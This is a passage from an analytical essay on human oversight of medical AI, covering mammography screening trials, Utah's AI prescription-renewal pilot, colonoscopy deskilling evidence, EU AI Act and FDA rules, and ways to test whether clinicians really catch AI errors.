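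Follow-up, too, can reveal a fault in the software only at the level of the programme. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 women's scans a year and 1.6 in every 1,000 women later have an interval cancer. She can expect eight, but chance could easily make it five or eleven. If a software fault raised the expected number to 12, she would have little reason to suspect anything. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, the expected number is 160, give or take about 13, so a rise to 240 would be unmistakable.

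Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting is fairly easy because a region in principle only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. After installation, people must set the cut-off score, test each update and count the interval cancers for as long as the software runs. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, those people could have meaningful human control over the programme, provided they understand the software and accept responsibility for its results.

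### Price's case against constant review

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks policy relies too heavily on individual clinicians, and he would go further than Sweden has. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the physicians and other providers treating the patient, and that research shows they are poorly prepared for it. They lack time, they come to trust a machine that is usually right, and many trained before medical AI was taught.

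He adds in an interview with the University of Michigan Law School that one of the main promises of AI is to bring specialist care to people who have no specialist. If an ophthalmologist has to check each of the software's answers, those patients are no better off.

The Regulatory Review describes his two-stage remedy. As long as clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals should give them a clear, limited task and support them in it. In the longer term, regulators should evaluate AI as an independent tool, under conditions where clinicians check little or nothing and may have little expertise. Experts would spot-check products already on sale or audit random samples of their work. A developer would then have to prove that its software was safe even if no doctor caught its mistakes.

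MASAI supports part of this argument, because the programme removed nearly half of the human readings without a clear loss of safety. But a radiologist still read every scan, and her judgement kept recalls down. If the programme had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled about 12% of the women screened instead of 2.2%. A stricter cut-off would reduce recalls but miss more cancers. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it doesn't show how well Price's longer-term plan would work in breast screening.

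### AI alone against AI with a doctor

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made the bolder claim that once an AI is consistently better than doctors, their attempts to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse (as reported in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Their best evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved the results where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. The second finding is what one would expect if reviewers spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones.

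Medical Economics reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another study that the essay cites, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians reviewed 302 of those cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 15.9%.

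These gaps are large, though the restrictions on the physicians probably widened the one in Microsoft's test. Neither comparison measures how much a doctor would improve or worsen the AI's answers by reviewing them. Emanuel and his co-authors also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

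The results of the 106 experiments may also apply less to a programme like Sweden's than to a doctor working alone with software. Their average does not rule out a better division of labour. In MASAI, the software selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and radiologists interpreted the images. Whether this works better than the software alone depends on the task and has to be tested for each one.

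### What an audit can miss

If clinicians stop checking each case, a hospital needs another way to find errors. Price's own *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) shows that hospitals in the United States are far from having one, and that errors there often go unnoticed. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, but they do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy or poor results in one group of patients. Five products accounted for 98% of the reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Almost a third of reports about medical devices in general arrive late, and most of those are more than six months late.

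Another difficulty with screening is that errors are rare. Suppose a programme randomly selects 500 scans that had one reader and asks an expert to read them again. At MASAI's overall rate, fewer than one of those women on average would later have an interval cancer, and it might not be visible on her scan even to someone looking for it. The expert could check 500 scans every month and still learn almost nothing about missed cancers.

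Waiting to count the interval cancers gives a much better answer, but it takes two years. In the programme of 100,000 women, a fault that raised the number of interval cancers from 160 to 240 would cause 80 extra cases for each year it went unnoticed.

For a quicker check, programmes can run each new version of the software on old scans with known outcomes, as the Norwegian researchers did, before using it on patients. They can also monitor the scores. If 12% of scans normally get a 10 and one month the figure is 20%, the region may have bought a new scanner that the software reads badly. Neither check would catch everything, since the share of tens could stay at 12% while the software gave them to the wrong scans.

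All of this costs money, which Price accepts is a serious problem for his proposal. American insurers rarely pay for monitoring, so poorer health systems may be unable to afford it and richer ones have little incentive to do it. Small hospitals also have too few patients. Even with an excellent audit team, a hospital that screened 5,000 women a year would have the same problem of small numbers as an individual radiologist, so it would have to pool its results with other hospitals. Sweden's public programmes make that fairly easy, but a rural American clinic that gave up clinician review before joining such a scheme would have neither clinician review nor adequate monitoring.

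### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying something closer to Price's longer-term plan. The company Doctronic uses AI there to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

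The software may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and it cannot change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how human review will decrease. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacist, who can still refer them to a physician at the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, and that the third phase will rely on random sampling.

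In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

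Those numbers are reassuring for a system backed up by a doctor. The state now requires 250 renewals in each group of drugs before Doctronic can apply for the second phase, after originally planning to require 250 in total. That is an improvement, but 250 is still a small number. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2% (3/250), or one in 83.

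The second phase also changes what checking can achieve. Suppose the software recommends 10,000 renewals and both physicians would have rejected 3% of them, or 300. A 10% sample would contain about 30 of these, enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. The other 270 would go to pharmacists without a physician seeing them. An audit can measure how often the software is wrong and lead someone to repair it, but it doesn't help most of the patients affected in the meantime. Here the harm would probably be slight. In an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah office said that no disagreement had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Leaving most errors uncaught would be much harder to accept if they were missed cancers.

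The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state has since set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The State of Utah replies, in effect, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

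The dispute partly depends on how doctors handle renewals now. Automation would remove a useful check if they ask each patient about side effects. But if they approve a list of requests between appointments, software that asks every patient the same questions might detect more. Utah has not published a comparison of the two, and it said in an early update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

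A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even in the second phase, when she may never see it. The state says she approves it through the protocol that physicians set for the software. This could give her real control if she can change the protocol and sees the audit results. Otherwise, her position would be much like that of the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

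Price's plan, like Sweden's programme, assumes that people can step in when the software fails. The Polish study is the best-known evidence that this ability may weaken.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI can mark possible growths on the video, which in randomised trials has raised the rate by about eight percentage points.

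Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI.

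| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues could not fully adjust for this because they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The doctors may also have been working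 faster, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

The last row of the table makes these explanations more plausible. Detection *with* AI was also lower than it had been before anyone had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or pace would lower detection both with and without AI. Loss of skill could also lower both, since the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view, but one would normally expect the AI to make up for at least part of that loss.

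Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which might be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and they kept practising without AI, performing 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, which is a change in attention rather than skill. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for a month, since attention ought to recover within days and a lost skill would take longer.

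The design-and-training account is that doctors learned from using the AI to wait for a mark on the screen. The institutional account would be that the sudden rise in patients was responsible. The study cannot separate the two explanations because the changes came within about six weeks of each other.

The Polish results also suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. The last two rows of the table, taken alone, would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without AI will overstate the benefit. The same could happen in mammography trials when the same radiologists read scans for both groups.

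Later evidence suggests the opposite. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists in Japan for three years, and the endoscopists' detection rate without AI kept improving. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But a letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the AI, with a rate of invasive cancer more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook. This study was observational too, so the patients examined with and without AI may have differed in some way that it did not record.

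So we do not know whether AI erodes endoscopists' skill. A trial that randomly assigned whole centres to start using AI at different times would provide much stronger evidence than either study.

### Keeping a skill in practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it cannot handle, but people need the routine work to stay skilled enough for those cases. A hospital that names a doctor as the fallback for its software needs her to do the task well at short notice, perhaps after months of watching the software do it.

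The airline industry has dealt with this problem for longer. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, now flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended regular training in manual flying for such situations. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

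Sometimes the skills that fade are the less obvious ones. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. For a radiologist, the equivalent might be noticing that the AI's scores no longer make sense, a skill she would not practise by reading more scans in the usual way.

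Airlines build practice into pilots' jobs. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots return to the simulator regularly for tests that include failures. A hospital could similarly schedule sessions without AI. However, the Polish doctors in effect had such sessions on every day when the AI was off, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the drop, spending some time without it is not enough to maintain skill. The doctors would also need to see their detection rates with and without AI, and someone would have to act if the gap grew.

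Practising on patients also has a drawback, because if AI finds adenomas that doctors miss, a patient who comes on a day without it gets a worse examination. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old mammograms with known outcomes, including mammograms of cancers that the software missed. Endoscopists would find this harder, because a recording lets them practise spotting a growth but not steering the camera to it.

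A fallback also needs enough people. If Sweden's software failed, the programme would have to return to two readers for every scan. After cutting its readings by 44%, it would need 79% more than it does now (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79), and a region that had cut radiologists' posts to match could not supply them. It would have to postpone screening or let one radiologist read each scan without AI, which MASAI did not test. Keeping some of the saved hours for practice would help with both problems. A radiologist who used to read mammograms for 20 hours a week now saves almost nine, so a weekly hour of test scans would take about a ninth of that time.

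## What European and American rules require of human oversight

The European Union and the United States mainly regulate the AI software. A hospital can weaken radiologists' checks on the AI without changing that software, by cutting their posts after installing it. The EU's AI Act does give hospitals some duties, but neither the Act nor the American guidance on decision-support software sets a minimum time for review.

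### What developers must build

The AI Act divides oversight between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the rule for providers, requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

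- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 covers two of the four conditions for an effective check, knowledge and the ability to intervene. Software that sent a patient an all-clear before the radiologist could stop it would probably break the rule.

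The duty on automation bias is weaker. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and a warning in the manual might be enough. The Pakistani doctors who took a 20-hour course on AI presumably knew about the problem, but planted errors still lowered their scores. A strict regulator could argue that oversight is "effective" only if tests show that users catch errors, but Article 14 does not mention such tests.

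The article requires a minimum number of reviewers for one technology. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article sets no such minimum for medicine.

### What hospitals must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. According to *The EU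 AI Act*, breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 26 also requires that the person overseeing the software have authority, so a hospital could hardly give a trainee that job and also forbid her to depart from the software's results.

The article does not mention time or staffing. "Support" could include enough time to check, but the next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could cite that freedom to defend a crowded schedule. A doctor could reply that she cannot oversee anything in 20 seconds, so the hospital has not supported her. No court has settled the question, because the article does not apply yet.

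Neither article protects an overseer from reprisal. A doctor with the authority to override the software may still get a bad appraisal for doing so. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a doctor who overrides an output has not reported a breach. Article 2(11), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets countries and unions add protection through national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so European nurses could negotiate a clause like the one at Montefiore. Employers must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but they don't have to do so again when they later cut the time for checking it.

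### A weaker duty to train staff

A separate rule, Article 4, concerns *AI literacy*, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. It covers all AI systems, including ambient scribes and other tools that may not count as high-risk. At first, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most.

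A hospital that offers a reasonable course may therefore comply even if some of its doctors learn nothing from it. Article 26 is stricter because it requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. Of the two, only Article 4 is in force so far.

### When the rules will reach medical devices

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, which is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which may include some patient triage software.

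Both articles will apply directly to medical devices, alongside device law. Regulated products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I must meet the Act's own requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the remaining requirements have to come from each product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

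This arrangement may not last. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can relax some of the Act's duties. These can include the duties in Article 14, but not those in Article 26. A broader proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for AI devices, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains.

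The Omnibus directs the Commission to add the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, to machinery law, but does not require an equivalent of Article 26. If legislators did the same for medical devices, developers would still have to build in an override, but the Act would no longer require hospitals to give anyone the authority to use it.

Older products will also be exempt for a while, and some may be exempt permanently. If a company sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, hospitals can keep buying and using that model under the old rules until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could buy a scan reader in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26 because the same model was already on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, a deadline that may apply to some public hospitals. How long the exemption lasts will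 depend largely on whether regulators treat a routine software update as a significant change.

### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

In the United States, the possibility of human review can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on it. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

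1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as patients' records and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well a radiologist can check it.

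The FDA recommends that developers who want to meet the fourth criterion explain in plain language what information the software uses and how they built and tested it. The output should also show what is missing from the patient's record. One program in the guidance ranks cancer drugs for a patient. It qualifies because it provides full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies that best match her case. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It does not qualify because doctors cannot tell which information in the record it uses or what most influenced its advice.

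The criterion therefore secures much of the knowledge condition. It does not ensure that professionals have enough time, because it depends on what the developer intends, not on what happens in a hospital. In its examples, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", although reading several clinical studies in full could take hours. The FDA advises developers to put the most important information first and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow it.

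The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in emergencies because people lack the time to consider other information properly. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, and the guidance classes sepsis alerts as devices. The FDA does not plan to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few routine measurements, but it does regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical".

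The same reasoning should apply when a doctor has 90 seconds per patient because her clinic is overbooked, but the software is still exempt. The reasoning has only partial support. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people under time pressure relied more on the system but did not clearly accept more of its errors.

Regulating more software as medical devices would not give doctors more time either, because hospitals would still set their schedules. The FDA's requirements would apply to the developer and its product.

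### A hospital halves the time for review

Suppose a hospital buys the cancer-drug program and allows its oncologists ten minutes per patient to check the ranking. A year later, the hospital cuts this to five minutes so that they can see more patients. In the United States, the program is exempt. In Europe, it would probably be a high-risk medical device, and we assume Articles 14 and 26 already apply to it.

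| Condition | EU: Articles 14 and 26 | US: independent-review criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developer must make the system understandable; hospital must choose competent, trained overseers | Developer must explain the basis for the advice |
| Time | No explicit rule; "support" might include it | Assumed for decisions that are not urgent |
| Authority | Hospital must give it, but the articles do not forbid reprisal | Assumed, since the doctor makes the decision |
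| Ability to intervene | Developer must provide a way to override and stop the system | Assumed, since the software only advises |

The American developer has done nothing wrong under the FDA's guidance, because it designed the program for doctors with enough time, and the hospital's new schedule does not change that intention. The hospital has not broken the guidance either, because the guidance is about software and is not binding. An oncologist who objected would have to rely on something else, such as the hospital's fear of a malpractice suit.

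Her European colleague has a better argument, but it might not succeed. The hospital trained her and lets her reject the program's ranking, so she would have to show that five minutes is not the "necessary support". Her case would be much stronger if the developer's instructions said that a proper review takes ten minutes. Article 14 lets developers leave some oversight measures to the hospital, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions. But few developers will want to state a review time that makes their product look slow.

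The duty to stop using a dangerous system might also help her, but only if somebody has evidence of danger. If the hospital tested its oncologists and found that they now missed twice as many errors, it might have to report the problem and suspend the program. A hospital that never ran such a test could more easily say it had no reason for concern.

### The case for general duties

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, rather than a fixed minimum time for each check. A single minimum would often be wrong because the time needed for a proper check varies so much between tasks. If a better display halved the time a check took, a fixed minimum would also waste the saving.

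Precise rules can also be burdensome. *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's existing duties. In the United States, the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

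The Chamber supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. These factors are sensible for deciding which outputs most need checking, but they don't measure how much time a person has to check them.

### The case for measurable duties

General duties are hard to enforce. An inspector can ask for training certificates and a list of overseers, but a hospital where nobody reads the AI's outputs could supply both. General duties can also be unfair to hospitals, which risk a large fine without knowing how much support is "necessary". A head of radiology who asks for another staff position cannot show her managers that the law requires it.

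*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that the Act relies on oversight when "there is no evidence that it actually works". That claim is too strong, since reviewers in many experiments caught some of the errors. But results varied so much between tasks that a hospital cannot assume its own reviewers are effective without testing them.

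Europe may be able to introduce measures without a new law. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and the Omnibus extends that duty to Article 26. The guidelines could explain how a hospital can show that its oversight works.

### Review time and override rates

The simplest measure is how long a doctor has each output open. She can satisfy it by leaving the file open while she answers email. An average is even easier to satisfy, because a doctor who spends four minutes on half of the outputs and ignores the rest still averages two minutes.

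It would be better to measure the time the hospital provides. If staff approve 12,000 outputs a month and the hospital schedules 400 hours for the work, they have at most two minutes for each. An inspector could calculate this without watching anyone. The hospital could still cheat by scheduling the hours and then filling them with other tasks, so the inspector would also have to talk to staff.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. As before, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the chance that the doctor rejects a wrong output and *s* the chance that she rejects a right one. Then

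override rate = (1 − *a*)*c* + *as*

A doctor's override rate doesn't show whether they reviewed the AI's outputs carefully. If the AI is 95% accurate, a careful doctor who rejects 80% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones has an override rate of 5.9%. A doctor who rejects 5.9% of outputs at random without reading them has the same rate. If regulators set a minimum rate, doctors could meet it by rejecting outputs over trivial details. A maximum rate would punish doctors for disagreeing with the AI.

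A sudden change in the override rate is more informative. If overrides fell from 6% to 2% in the month the hospital halved review time, while the software and patient mix stayed the same, the doctors had probably stopped checking properly.

### Tests with planted errors

The most direct way to measure oversight is to count how many planted errors doctors catch. The software would block any they miss, as it could with draft replies to patients. Airport security services similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. This method doesn't suit some clinical tasks. A fake sepsis alert, for example, would take a nurse away from patients who need her.

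A hospital could cheat by planting obvious errors, such as a pregnancy in a man's record, or by telling staff when to expect them. An outside body could prevent some of this by choosing the errors and the dates, and it should include omissions as well as false statements. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Even without cheating, frequent tests could make doctors more alert than usual, so the results would overstate the hospital's normal performance.

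Doctors could catch every planted error by rejecting every output, so the hospital also has to check how often they reject sound ones, for instance by having an expert review a sample of their overrides. If managers punished individuals for missing planted errors, needless rejections would probably become more common. Individual scores would also be unreliable, because a doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from six to ten in a test of ten.

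The hospital could use larger tests to check whether it had cut review time too far. It might plant 100 errors among its oncologists' cases before reducing the time from ten minutes per case to five, and another 100 afterwards. Comparing the share of errors caught in each test would usually reveal a fall from 80% to 60%, but would probably miss a fall to 75%. The oncologists would spend about 25 hours on the tests in total.

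A regulator could require such a test whenever a hospital cut review time by more than a set amount, and make the hospital restore the time if its oncologists caught clearly fewer errors. The hospital could still organise its own resources, as Article 26 allows, and could keep the shorter reviews if a better display made up for them. But it would have an incentive to run the first test in its busiest week, when the oncologists were already missing errors, so the outside body would have to choose that date too.
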